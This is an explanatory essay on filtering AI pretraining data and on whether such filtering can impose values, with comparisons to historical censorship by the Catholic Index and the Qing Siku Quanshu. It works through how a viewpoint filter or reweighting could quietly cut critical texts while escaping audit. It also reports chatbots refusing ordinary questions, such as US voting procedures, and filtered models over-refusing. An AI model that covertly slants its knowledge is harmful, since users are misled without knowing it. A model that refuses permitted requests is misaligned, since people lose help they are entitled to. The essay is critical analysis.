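# Filtering AI Training Data to Impose Values, and the Lessons of Past Censorship

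## What a pretraining corpus is and how it is filtered

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of existing text that comes mostly from the public web. Developers first pass the web text through rules and classifiers, called pretraining filters, which remove most of it, usually because it is spam, navigation menus, pornography, duplicates or text in the wrong language. Developers can also filter out a page because of the author's view of a government, and people who later ask the model questions will not see that the page is missing.

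### Where developers can control a model

In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI gives an unusually full account of how it trained one family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by a much shorter "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage on long documents. These stages produce a base model, which can continue any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, the model learns to behave as one. It is trained first to imitate example conversations, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks that reward good attempts. For the largest Olmo 3 model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

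Once the model is in service, the company running it can add controls such as hidden instructions placed before the user's question and separate classifiers that block a question or an answer.

Pretraining filters, post-training and run-time controls differ in how deeply they affect a model. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) ranks them as part of a wider argument that safety methods can serve censors. A pretraining filter goes deepest. If a fact is absent from the corpus, the model cannot state it unless someone supplies it later, in post-training or in the prompt. A filter is also the most expensive control to change, because changing it means training a new model from the beginning. Post-training also alters the model's parameters, but more shallowly, and further training or clever prompts can undo it. Run-time controls leave the model's knowledge unchanged, and a company can add or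 withdraw a hidden instruction immediately at almost no cost.

### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an English article online about a lawsuit over sex education in local schools. Most developers would get it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. The newspaper can first ask particular crawlers to stay away by posting a file named robots.txt, which anyone can read. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that 9.5% of the million most visited websites shut out Common Crawl's crawler this way in September 2025.

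The next step is to remove pages from blocked domains. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of about 4.6 million addresses used to filter the RefinedWeb corpus. Some 4.5 million were pornographic sites, and a small category of 390, labelled "agressif", covered hate and racism. The addresses came from the UT1 blocklist, which schools use to control internet access and which Fabrice Prigent updates two or three times a week, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). The RefinedWeb team tested the list on 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million matched. They inspected by hand every site with more than 4,000 matches, and took harmless pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms off the list. A small newspaper blocked by mistake would have had too few matches to be inspected and would have stayed blocked, though its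 editor could find out because the list is public.

Software then extracts the page's text and applies language and quality rules. To build the FineWeb corpus, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) kept pages that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English. They dropped a page if 12% or fewer of its lines ended in punctuation, or if at least 67% of its lines were under 30 characters. They found cut-offs like these by comparing a better and a worse version of the same crawl, then training small models to see which rules raised test scores. The rules don't depend on what a page means. They keep the newspaper article but would drop a list of political prisoners with one name per line. Because Penedo and colleagues released their code, an outsider can rerun it on Common Crawl and recover what it discards.

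A keyword list is a crude filter. C4, an early and much-used corpus, excluded any page containing a single word from a list of "bad words", and an article on sex education could easily contain one. The RefinedWeb team refused to apply such lists to the body of a page because earlier research had found that they also remove legal and medical text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a newer compromise, used for the German-first model ELMOD, that drops a page only when the ratio of listed terms exceeds 0.005. If that ratio is counted over words, an 800-word article with three listed terms scores 0.00375 and is kept, whereas the C4 rule would have deleted it. In either case, the developer chooses the list and the tolerance, and the only record of them is what the developer publishes.

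If other papers reprinted the article, deduplication removes the copies. For Olmo 3, this step cut 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion by keeping only the most recently crawled page in each group of near-identical ones. Penedo and colleagues instead deduplicated each of their 96 snapshots separately, so copies of one article could remain in many snapshots. Engineers choose between these methods on technical grounds, but the choice affects how often a model is trained on a message that many sites carry word for word.

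The last step is to judge each page as a whole. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. A developer picks a small set of documents to represent high quality, trains a classifier to distinguish them from the bulk of the web, ranks every page by its score and keeps a top fraction. Penedo and colleagues used a variant for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. They wrote a prompt of a few paragraphs asking the language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for usefulness in school teaching, then trained a small classifier on most of those ratings. Keeping only pages that the classifier scored 3 or higher left about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Pages on history, culture and politics became a larger share of the data, while pages on business, finance and law became a smaller share. An article about a lawsuit over schools could be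 kept or removed depending on the wording of the prompt. The prompt, ratings and classifier are all public.

Developers in 2026 often write their own definition of quality. The company Reflection did so for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It had a strong language model label several hundred thousand documents according to a handwritten prompt, then trained a small classifier to imitate its labels. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the English web text shrank from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after deduplication, 14.9 trillion after the quality rules and 6.7 trillion after the classifier. Reflection also tested its classifier and two widely used public ones, one of them from FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of documents that its staff had labelled by hand. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the public classifiers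 scored 0.65 and 0.52, and Reflection's scored 0.91. Because Reflection picked the documents and the labels, the gap shows that careful engineers define quality quite differently, not that the public classifiers were wrong.

The threshold can also vary by subject. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting documents into 26 topics and then setting a cut-off for each, lower in fields where rare knowledge would otherwise disappear.

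Filtering records are often much less detailed than FineWeb's. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that JD.com, the Chinese retailer, added a classifier to its pipeline to detect "policy-prohibited data", but it does not state the policy, so readers cannot tell what the company removed.

### Other ways to shape a corpus

Developers can change what a model is trained on by reweighting text as well as by deleting it. Ettinger and colleagues divided their web text into 24 topics, including "Politics", and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then decided how much of each to use. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored them on test questions and computed the best mixture, which leaned heavily towards science and software. Within a topic, they repeated the better pages. In one example, they drop the lowest 40% of pages and include the top 5% seven times. Reweighting can reduce a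 subject to almost nothing even though a search of the corpus still finds examples of it.

Rewriting a page keeps its subject but changes its words. JD.com's engineers had a language model rewrite good web pages in new styles and turn others into questions and answers. They meant to preserve the meaning, but the corpus then contains a model's version of what the original author wrote. Developers also add text that was never on the web. Synthetic text made up more than 60% of all tokens in JoyAI-LLM Flash's midtraining. An audit of only the deleted pages would miss both the rewritten and the added text.

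These techniques can filter by topic or by viewpoint, and this distinction matters most for the imposition of values. A topic filter removes texts on a subject whatever view they take, as the gambling category of a blocklist does. A viewpoint filter removes the texts on one side and keeps the rest, as it would if a developer dropped articles against the sex-education syllabus and kept those in favour. Both filters could consist of a prompt and a threshold, differing only in a few sentences of the prompt. In practice, a topic filter can also favour one side, because people on different sides do not write about the same things equally often. If only a government's critics write about a massacre, a topic filter on the massacre removes their criticism and leaves the government's statements on other subjects.

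Quality filters can be biased in a similar way without anyone intending it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained to prefer Wikipedia and a corpus of web pages called OpenWebText favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) also cites earlier work that found implicit cultural biases in standard filters.

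### Why "unfiltered" is not a neutral option

An obvious remedy would be to stop filtering, and there is some support for this on performance grounds alone. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but larger models, given enough passes over the data, predicted test text best after training on the whole sample.

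Quality filters are still needed for now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using their full pool of 240 trillion tokens might become the best choice at around 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations. Beam's pretraining took roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, about 300,000 times fewer, by the common rule of six operations per active parameter per token. But Reflection found that larger test models did best with a looser cut-off, which moved from the top three quality tiers to the top six as the models grew, and it kept nine of twenty tiers for Beam. Quality therefore becomes a less convincing reason for a strict filter as a developer's computing power increases.

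The "unfiltered" pool in these experiments was Common Crawl, which is itself a selection. It holds a fraction of the web, and the web is an uneven sample of what people think and say. When the RefinedWeb team sorted its Common Crawl text by language, 58% of documents were in English, and Hindi, the third most spoken language in the world, was not among the twenty most common other languages. Publishers skew the sample further by blocking crawlers. Among 3,668 news outlets that a media-rating site had assessed, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of those rated politically neutral blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Between the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. This comparison cannot separate the effect of blocking from other changes in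 the web over those years, but whatever the cause, a developer who uses everything the crawler collects is training on the skewed sample.

Reddit users unknowingly chose the texts in an older corpus, the one used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. It consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three points of "karma", the site's measure of approval.

### Hard and soft censorship

Users see a filter's effects only in a model's answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hard censorship from soft censorship in these answers. In hard censorship, the model openly refuses. It may return an error message or a fixed sentence, which the paper attributes to run-time rules, or a refusal written for that particular prompt, which the paper attributes to post-training. In soft censorship, the model silently omits a fact or viewpoint from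 an answer that looks complete, such as a biography of Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. A pretraining filter lends itself to soft censorship, since a model that has never read about an event has no knowledge of it to withhold.

Noels and colleagues use the word "censorship" without requiring proof of intent, which outsiders can seldom obtain. They compare models with one another and count it as an omission when most mention a fact about a person and one does not. This works when a single developer departs from the rest, but if most developers draw on the same filtered corpora, the method can't detect a fact missing from all of their models.

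### When selection becomes the imposition of values

Every corpus reflects somebody's choices, so an objection has to rest on whether a particular choice imposes values on people who have not agreed to them. Ball and Hackemann propose two tests for misuse, and failing either is enough to establish it. A control fails the first if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including the freedoms of expression and thought and access to information in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It fails the second if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor appeal against it.

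Some cases are easy to judge with these tests. A ruler who orders every report of a massacre removed from a national corpus fails both. Ball and Hackemann concede that other cases remain unsettled, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, and because anyone judging the matter is influenced by their own background. The 390 "agressif" sites on the RefinedWeb blocklist are among these unsettled cases.

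Removing an article from a corpus leaves it online, so whether the filter restricts access to information depends on how much people rely on models instead of looking for themselves. The second test is hard to apply to ordinary commerce. Penedo and colleagues note that companies often guard their filtering methods as trade secrets, so users of most commercial models already cannot see the decision, and the result depends on what counts as being "at their expense". A company that drops erotic fiction to reassure its corporate customers serves its own interest, and users would disagree about whether they had lost anything. The second test also does not cover a filter that a majority openly supports but that harms a minority. Only the first test could rule out such a filter, and only if human rights law recognises the minority's complaint. A quality classifier that reduces the share of text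 by rural or poorer writers may fall outside both tests, since nobody set out to silence them and no powerful actor necessarily benefits.

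## The argument that filtering can serve censors as well as safety

The two tests for misuse are part of Ball and Hackemann's longer argument that whatever stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb could also stop it from describing a massacre, so researchers who improve safety methods also improve methods that censors can use. Ball works on AI safety and Hackemann is a political scientist, both at LMU Munich. Their paper won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, according to SODA Lab's *Paper Alert* (2026). It argues from other people's evidence and contains no new experiment.

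### The argument step by step

Ball and Hackemann begin by claiming that alignment methods have no built-in purpose. They point out that a common definition of AI alignment, making systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", doesn't specify whose values. Their claim is hard to dispute for pretraining filters, since a developer could train the same kind of classifier to find text about nerve agents or about a protest movement.

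The argument also depends on someone having both the motive and the means to censor. Ball and Hackemann name governments and the companies that train large models. Governments seldom train models themselves, but they can order companies to train them a certain way, and they can invoke national security to extend a law against "harmful content" to dissent. The companies choose the training data, so they can filter it without a government order. Ball and Hackemann leave aside people who adapt other companies' models, because these people have less money and reach fewer users.

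Ball and Hackemann then argue that misuse has already begun. Their main cases are China's 2023 rules requiring AI output to reflect "socialist core values", and the changes Elon Musk made to the chatbot Grok after disagreeing with its answers. These cases support their general argument better than they support its application to pretraining. Grok's shifts apparently came from edits to its hidden instructions, and most of the Chinese evidence concerns refusals by finished chatbots. On pretraining, Ball and Hackemann rely mainly on press reports that Chinese companies remove "problematic" text before training and that state media have built collections of approved text.

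Ball and Hackemann's last premise is that the possible harm is growing. In a survey of six countries, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, supply the models, and the advocacy group Freedom House has recorded 15 consecutive years of decline in internet freedom. They conclude that alignment research should continue, but that researchers should plan for deliberate misuse as they already plan for accidents.

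### Why a censor would choose the slowest tool

Ball and Hackemann's ranking of the three kinds of control by depth is one row of a wider comparison:

| | Pretraining filter | Post-training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pretraining pipeline | The model's parameters | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
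| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

On every row but the last, a censor would do better with run-time control, and an experiment with two Chinese AI services suggests how precise it can be. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes how researchers submitted 1,024 randomly chosen opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and narrowed them down to the ones that triggered a refusal. It names three, which were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, an intellectual purged under Mao, and the Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng. All three triggered the filter at Moonshot. The Cheng paragraph also triggered the filter at Z.ai, where the search stopped before testing the other two. The refusals of the Cheng paragraph may not have been political, because it also mentions an accusation of "soliciting prostitutes",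 which a filter for sexual content might catch.

Run-time filters have two weaknesses for a censor. Outsiders can find the filters, as these researchers did with about a thousand paragraphs. The filters also run on the company's servers, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

A pretraining filter has neither weakness, and it may cost much less than the amount shown in the table. The high cost is for a training run, which a developer about to train a new model will pay for anyway. Adding one more category to an existing filter costs almost nothing. The expense therefore protects users against a censor who arrives after training or wants a quick change, but does little to stop one who is present when the developer plans the next model.

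Filtering also prevents users from recovering the removed knowledge with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions. Some libertarians value jailbreaks as a kind of "freedom insurance", much like the private networks that let people get round internet censorship, but a jailbreak can only release knowledge that the model already has. Further training can restore missing knowledge, but this can take more data than restoring knowledge that was suppressed after training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models and then measured how much medical text it took to restore the lost ability. At their largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed about 1.5 times as much as one that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning",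 a post-training method for suppressing knowledge. A model trained with only individual medical words and phrases removed needed about 13 times as much as the model that had gone through unlearning.

Wang and Göksel point out in *AI Alignment Is Censorship* that omissions can also spread from one generation of models to the next without anyone filtering again, because developers increasingly train new models on text written by older ones.

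A pretraining filter still has considerable limits as a tool for censors. It has no effect on news that breaks after training, and it cannot stop a user from pasting in a banned article or a model with web search from finding one. It therefore suits subjects on which the authorities settled their position long ago, such as an old massacre or the history of a disputed border. A censor would need run-time controls to suppress information about a protest that happened this morning.

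### How little a viewpoint filter has to remove

A keyword list can remove a named event, but separating critics from supporters takes a classifier that can judge what a text is saying. The effect of such a classifier on the corpus is simple to calculate. Let *s* be the share of texts on a topic that are critical. If the filter keeps a fraction *a* of the critical texts and a fraction *b* of the others, the critical share afterwards is

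new share = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents includes one million (0.1%) on the topic, of which 300,000 are critical, so *s* is 30%. The filter keeps a tenth of the critical texts and all the others, so *a* is 10% and *b* is 100%. That leaves 30,000 critical texts and 700,000 others, which cuts the critical share from 30% to about 4%. The filter has removed 270,000 documents, only 0.027% of the corpus. Someone who compared the size of the corpus before and after, or read a random thousand of its documents, would almost certainly notice nothing.

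Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects the critical share. If the two are equal, as in a topic filter that treats both sides alike, the share stays at 30% however much the filter removes. Since only the ratio matters, a developer can get nearly the same reduction without deleting anything. Using each of the 700,000 other texts seven times, as the Olmo 3 team did with its best pages, lowers the critical share to about 6%. An auditor might notice that the topic had become about five times as large in the training data, unless the developer also gave the whole topic less weight.

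The formula describes the corpus and does not predict what a model will say. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation between the political content of pretraining data and the stances of the models trained on it, and warns that people with bad intentions could exploit the link. The correlation does not show how far a model's answers would move if the critical share fell from 30% to 4%. The 30,000 remaining texts also matter, because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, trained on English pages with an occasional French phrase, picked up some basic French. A filter that misses one critical text in ten would therefore be a poor way to erase a fact, but it could still make one account of the fact far more common than another, which may be enough for a censor.

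### What false alarms cost, and whom

The 0.027% figure holds only if the classifier never removes a document by mistake. Real classifiers do, and when the targeted documents are rare, they can remove more documents by mistake than correctly.

Suppose the censor wants to remove all one million documents on the topic from a dataset of one billion. The classifier catches 95% of them and raises false alarms on just 1% of everything else. It removes 950,000 targeted documents, but also 1% of the other 999 million, or about 10 million unrelated documents. Fewer than one in eleven of the removed documents was a target. To make no more than one mistake for every correct removal, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Published accuracy scores can hide this problem. Rathi and Radford, for example, trained their classifiers on text split evenly between medical and non-medical words,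 whereas the censor's target is 500 times rarer.

A censor can reduce the waste by filtering in two steps. If a list of names and places first picks out five million documents, including all one million targets, the classifier can wrongly remove only the other four million. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would remove 40,000 of them. The true rate would probably be higher, because documents that share the topic's vocabulary are harder to distinguish from the targets, but even at 10% it would wrongly remove 400,000 documents instead of 10 million.

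The waste might not deter a censor. Beam's quality classifier discarded more than half of the text that reached it, so a further loss of 1% would be small by comparison. Rathi and Radford found that they could compensate for a weak classifier by setting it to remove more text, because larger models learned the other subjects from what remained, although performance fell somewhat on all subjects.

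Most of the harm falls on people whose writing is removed by mistake, and on users who would have benefited from it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of ordinary safety and quality filters, gives some idea of what could be lost. Its annotators marked 54 sentences that a corpus should keep because they express political viewpoints, and 76 because they contain practical advice, some of it about health. Mistaken removals are also unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects. A classifier meant to detect writing about one protest movement would most easily confuse it with writing about others, so a 1% error rate across the whole corpus could remove a large share of the writing on a few related subjects.

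### Would a censored model recognise what it should suppress?

Chang (2024), a computer scientist at Stanford, argues in *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* that a pretraining filter defeats the censor's purpose, whereas the arguments so far treat it as useful to censors. Chang likens censorship before training to the Qin emperor's burning of books, and adds a technical objection. Classifiers learn to separate desirable from undesirable text by seeing examples of both, so a model that has seen no undesirable text cannot recognize it. A regime that censors the corpus may therefore end up with a model that cannot police the content it was built to control. Chang opposes government censorship altogether, but argues that anyone who must impose it should do so after training.

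Experiments with toxic language support the technical point. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering toxic text out of a corpus made a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained models of one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. When 4chan made up 10% of the data, a model's toxicity score on one test rose from 41 to 50 out of 100, but the toxicity was easier to correct. Mild steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxicity, lowered that model's score to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained only on clean text. Training on pairs of better and worse answers lowered the scores to 27 and 39 respectively. After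 training on example conversations, the two models' scores hardly differed. The advantage of steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiment suggests the opposite. Their filtered models could still tell medical words from non-medical ones almost as well as an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model filtered by removing individual medical words and phrases refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

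Rathi and Radford think the results on toxicity and medicine are compatible. A model that has never seen medical vocabulary can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic and harmless sentences largely share the same words, so unfamiliarity doesn't help a model tell them apart. Their filtered models also struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from the training data.

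If this explanation is right, Chang's objection applies much more to viewpoint filters than to topic filters. A model deprived of a whole topic could learn to refuse it, but a model that has read only favourable accounts of a government knows the vocabulary of its politics and might not recognise a critical argument when a user presents one. None of these experiments tested political viewpoints, so this remains a prediction. The objection also would not apply to every censor. A developer could train a separate classifier on the deleted texts and run it beside the model, so that the filtered model would not have to detect forbidden views itself. And a censor who wants users to hear only the official account does not need a model that recognises other accounts.

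### Is all alignment censorship?

Wang and Göksel, a doctoral researcher on online censorship and an engineer who works on language models, go further than Ball and Hackemann by arguing that alignment already is censorship, not just something that lends itself to it. They define censorship as the intentional suppression of content in an information system by states and corporations, and every method of alignment makes some outputs less likely. They accept that censorship in this sense can be justified. But they object that the flattering name "alignment" hides who holds the power, and that researchers on AI risk worry about dangerous models and dangerous users while neglecting the companies and states behind them.

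Their definition draws attention to real decisions. They mention that before the 2024 US election OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, and that ChatGPT declines to explain lock-picking, although people share guides to it on Instagram. They also suggest that companies might remove too much for legal rather than political reasons. American law largely shields social media platforms from liability for what their users post, but AI companies present themselves as producers of content and may not have that protection.

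The definition is too broad, though, to be much use as a test for pretraining filters. A company that deletes spam is intentionally suppressing content, so nearly every corpus would count as censored, and the definition wouldn't show which deletions are wrong. Ball and Hackemann try to identify those with their tests.

Another reply is to divide up what "alignment" covers. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating hard limits on what a model may do, which should hold even against determined attackers, from adjusting its behaviour to preferences and context. A developer that kept the two apart could defend removing instructions for nerve agents without having to defend every choice about tone or politics. The separation helps only if someone other than the censor decides which capabilities count as dangerous,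 because a government that regards organising a strike as a threat to national security would include it.

### Three replies, tested on a state that censors

People who think the danger is exaggerated, or worth accepting, have better replies than arguing over words. All of these replies are stronger when the concern is a company acting alone than when it is a government.

Most importantly, safety requires removing some training data. Ball and Hackemann agree, citing suicides linked to faulty chatbots and the help that an unrestricted model could give to terrorists. Rathi and Radford add that developers find it very hard to remove a dangerous ability once a model has it, so it is safer to act during pretraining. This justifies narrow filters on topics such as weapons, but not the removal of one side of a political argument. However, a state that censors also decides what counts as dangerous,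 and it can use the safety case as a respectable reason for censorship and the filters as a working tool. For knowledge with both good and bad uses, Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a complete one for trusted users. Even that arrangement would suit a government that wanted its officials to know more than its citizens.

Sceptics also reply that censors have easier methods, such as banning foreign models. Ball and Hackemann note that Western models are unavailable in China. This is a fair reason to doubt that pretraining filters will ever be a censor's main tool, but a weaker reason to think that censors will not use them, since a state can combine several methods and make companies bear the cost. A ban makes a filter more effective, because it takes away other models that users might have consulted. A filter also gives the state control over people who get past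 the easier barriers, for instance by downloading an approved model and stripping out its refusals.

The remaining reply is that courts and competition limit abuse. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act forbid some forms of manipulation and require companies to report on risks. The US Constitution would probably prevent the government from ordering developers to censor. But it might also protect a private owner who deliberately slants a model, since the First Amendment restrains the government and can protect a company's own speech. Competition would then be the main check on the owner, and it works only if users suspect an omission and can switch to a model without it.

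Neither check is dependable against a censoring state. Its courts may be enforcing the rule that requires the filter, and a ban can remove the competition. The effects can also reach users abroad. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a company selling in a large, strict market may apply that market's rules to everyone, because separate versions for each country cost more to maintain. This is more plausible for a pretraining filter than for hidden instructions, which a company can easily vary by country.

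Laws that make developers disclose their data to the authorities would not help either, since in this case the authorities ordered the filter. Ball and Hackemann concede that participants in the debate have not yet found an answer for cases where the state is the malicious actor, and they call for tests that outsiders can run on a finished model without its developer's cooperation.

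## How past censors worked, from their own records

Chang's comparison of pretraining filters to the Qin emperor's burning of books relies on a story that historians now accept only in part. In the traditional account, Li Si, chancellor to the First Emperor of China, proposed in 213 BC that officials burn every history except those of the emperor's own state, Qin, along with privately owned copies of the classic books of poetry and history, and the works of the philosophers. The account also says that the emperor had more than 460 scholars buried alive the next year. It comes from Sima Qian, a court official who wrote more than a century later under the Han, the dynasty that replaced the Qin, and who could flatter his own emperor by making an earlier one look bad.

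Modern historians agree that the First Emperor destroyed many books, and very few histories of the states he conquered survive. But his court employed specialists in the classics it is said to have burned, and writers of the period kept quoting those classics. No text earlier than Sima Qian's history mentions the executions of scholars. Some of the losses probably date from a few years later, when rebels burned the Qin palaces and their archives. Even Sima Qian describes a selective order, which spared books on medicine, divination, agriculture and forestry and let official scholars keep their copies of the banned books.

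Censors' own orders, lists and reports, and the books they marked, are better evidence than the next regime's account. These records are also biased, since officials wrote many of the reports to convince their superiors that they were working hard. But enough records survive from the Catholic Church after the Reformation, Qing China, the Soviet Union and Franco's Spain to establish who chose what to remove, by what criteria, and at what stage in a text's history.

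### The Catholic Index

After the Reformation, Catholic authorities published Indexes of Prohibited Books, which listed books Catholics were not allowed to read. The first appeared in Paris in 1544, and Rome issued its own in 1559 under Pope Paul IV. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Marcus, 2020), a history of how the Church censored medical books in Italy, describes three offices in Rome that shared the work of censorship: the pope's theologian, the Roman Inquisition and, from 1572, the Congregation of the Index. Authors and printers across Europe also faced review before publication, but the Indexes applied mainly to books already in circulation.

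The 1559 Index covered nearly 600 authors and sorted its prohibitions into three classes (Marcus, *Escaping the Index of Prohibited Books*, 2020). The first class banned all works by heretics, including all Protestants, whatever the subject. The second banned particular books by authors who were not heretics, and the third banned anonymous books and books of uncertain authorship. Rome also condemned works that heretics had merely edited, printed or commented on.

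Under these rules, censors judged most books by their source rather than their content, and like a domain blocklist, this shut out useful work. Nearly all of the 47 physicians on the list were there because of their religion, not their medicine. Protestants had edited or translated many of the best new editions of ancient medical writers, so Catholic doctors lost lawful access to those as well. The Duke of Tuscany's physician complained that monks had drawn up the Index without consulting any physicians or philosophers.

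Priests read the Church's lists of banned books from the pulpit, and officials nailed them to cathedral doors. Booksellers had to give the local inquisitor an inventory of their stock, and priests had to refuse absolution to anyone who owned a banned book. Local rulers often resisted. The Venetian government declared that the Inquisition would have to buy books before burning them, and the Duke of Florence suggested a "fire for show" to protect booksellers. In 1565 a cardinal in Bologna said that the Index had "done little" in the city. But some owners there did lose books. In 1559 a friend wrote to console the Bolognese naturalist Ulisse Aldrovandi on the burning of part of his library.

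Rome began to make exceptions within two months of publishing the Index. One was expurgation, in which owners, booksellers and clergy altered a book so that it could stay in use. They blacked out passages, pasted paper over them or cut out pages. In some copies they changed the letters of a Protestant author's name until it became nonsense. Deciding what to cut was slow. A plan for scholars in Padua to list the cuts for medical books had difficulties, partly because Rome and the regional centres failed to coordinate, and the official volume of cuts did not appear until 1607.

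Censors sometimes cut a single word. A bibliography of 1590 noted that the Protestant physician Leonhart Fuchs had written "usefully" about medicines. Following the Spanish Index of 1612, a censor crossed out "usefully" and left the rest of the entry because, Marcus explains, calling knowledge useful had come to imply that it was pious and Catholic. Readers could still learn what Fuchs had written about, but not that anyone approved of it. Deleting one word to remove a viewpoint is as fine-grained as Rathi and Radford's method of removing individual medical terms from training data.

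The other exception was the reading licence. In October 1558, before the Roman Index appeared, the pope's physician wrote to Aldrovandi about a forthcoming book on fish by the Swiss Protestant Conrad Gessner. He said that reading it would require a licence, which he was sure he would get. Professors in Bologna then sent Rome long lists of medical authors they considered necessary and harmless. The pope's theologian refused a general licence for the university and told doctors to apply individually for the books they most needed. In 1595 the physician Girolamo Mercuriale had to get a licence to take his library with him from Bologna to Pisa. By 1670 Francesco Redi, a doctor with a licence from the Inquisition, could joke to a Medici prince that banned books would make him lose his soul.

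Licence-holders usually had to make the official cuts in their copies. Marcus argues that the system suppressed some texts while creating a select readership for others, and calls it a limited form of promulgation. These readers were educated men who knew Latin and could claim a professional need. Rathi and Radford's proposal for trusted users would divide people similarly. The historical case suggests that such a system favours professions organised enough to argue for access. Doctors had an influential lobby, but ordinary readers of the Bible in Italian, which the 1559 Index also banned, did not.

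Evidence of the Church's censorship survives in the Roman archives of the Inquisition and the Congregation, which historians have been able to use since 1998, and in thousands of expurgated books in libraries around the world. Cataloguers often list the marks in these books as "ink damage" or the cuts as missing pages. An inked-out line is close to hard censorship, because a reader can see that something has been removed and look for a clean copy. When a printer reissued a book from its expurgated text, the marks disappeared, and the same cut became soft censorship.

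### The Siku Quanshu

The closest precedent for filtering a pretraining corpus is the *Siku Quanshu*, or *Complete Library of the Four Treasuries*, because the same project preserved and purged China's books. In 1772 the Qianlong Emperor ordered officials throughout the empire to collect all important books. He belonged to the Qing, a Manchu dynasty that had conquered China in the previous century after the fall of the Ming. According to Taiwan Review's *The Literary Way to Retribution* (1986), his order also required a general catalogue giving each book's date, author and main themes.

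The emperor himself set the first rules on quality. He told officials to ignore essays used to cram for the civil service examinations, genealogies of no use outside the family, and collections of letters. They were to buy books from shops at the market price, and to copy privately owned manuscripts and return the originals.

At first owners sent in few books because they were afraid. In 1751 a forged document criticising the emperor had led to a two-year investigation in which senior officials lost their posts for mishandling the case, and prosecutions over offensive writing had since multiplied. The emperor promised to return the books and not to punish owners for what was in them, since he could hardly ask for rare works and then condemn people over small flaws. Within three months, owners had handed in four to five thousand books.

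The purge began in earnest in 1774. By then the provinces had reported more than 10,000 titles without describing any of them as offensive. The emperor declared this impossible, given how many people had written hostile histories at the end of the Ming, and rebuked ten senior officials by name. He had already told two governors privately that offensive books should not survive to confuse later scholars. From then on, officials followed a regular procedure:

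1. Local officials announced which titles or kinds of content were offensive, so that owners could surrender them, and searched for others.
2. The provincial government read the suspect books and collected the carved woodblocks from which printers made copies.
3. The governor sent everything to the Grand Council, the emperor's inner cabinet, which reviewed the books and destroyed those it judged offensive.
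4. The council sent the titles of newly banned books back to every province, and the search began again.

The last step made the list of banned books grow with each round. A developer works similarly when a classifier flags suspect pages, staff confirm some of them, and the developer adds the confirmed pages to the classifier's training data.

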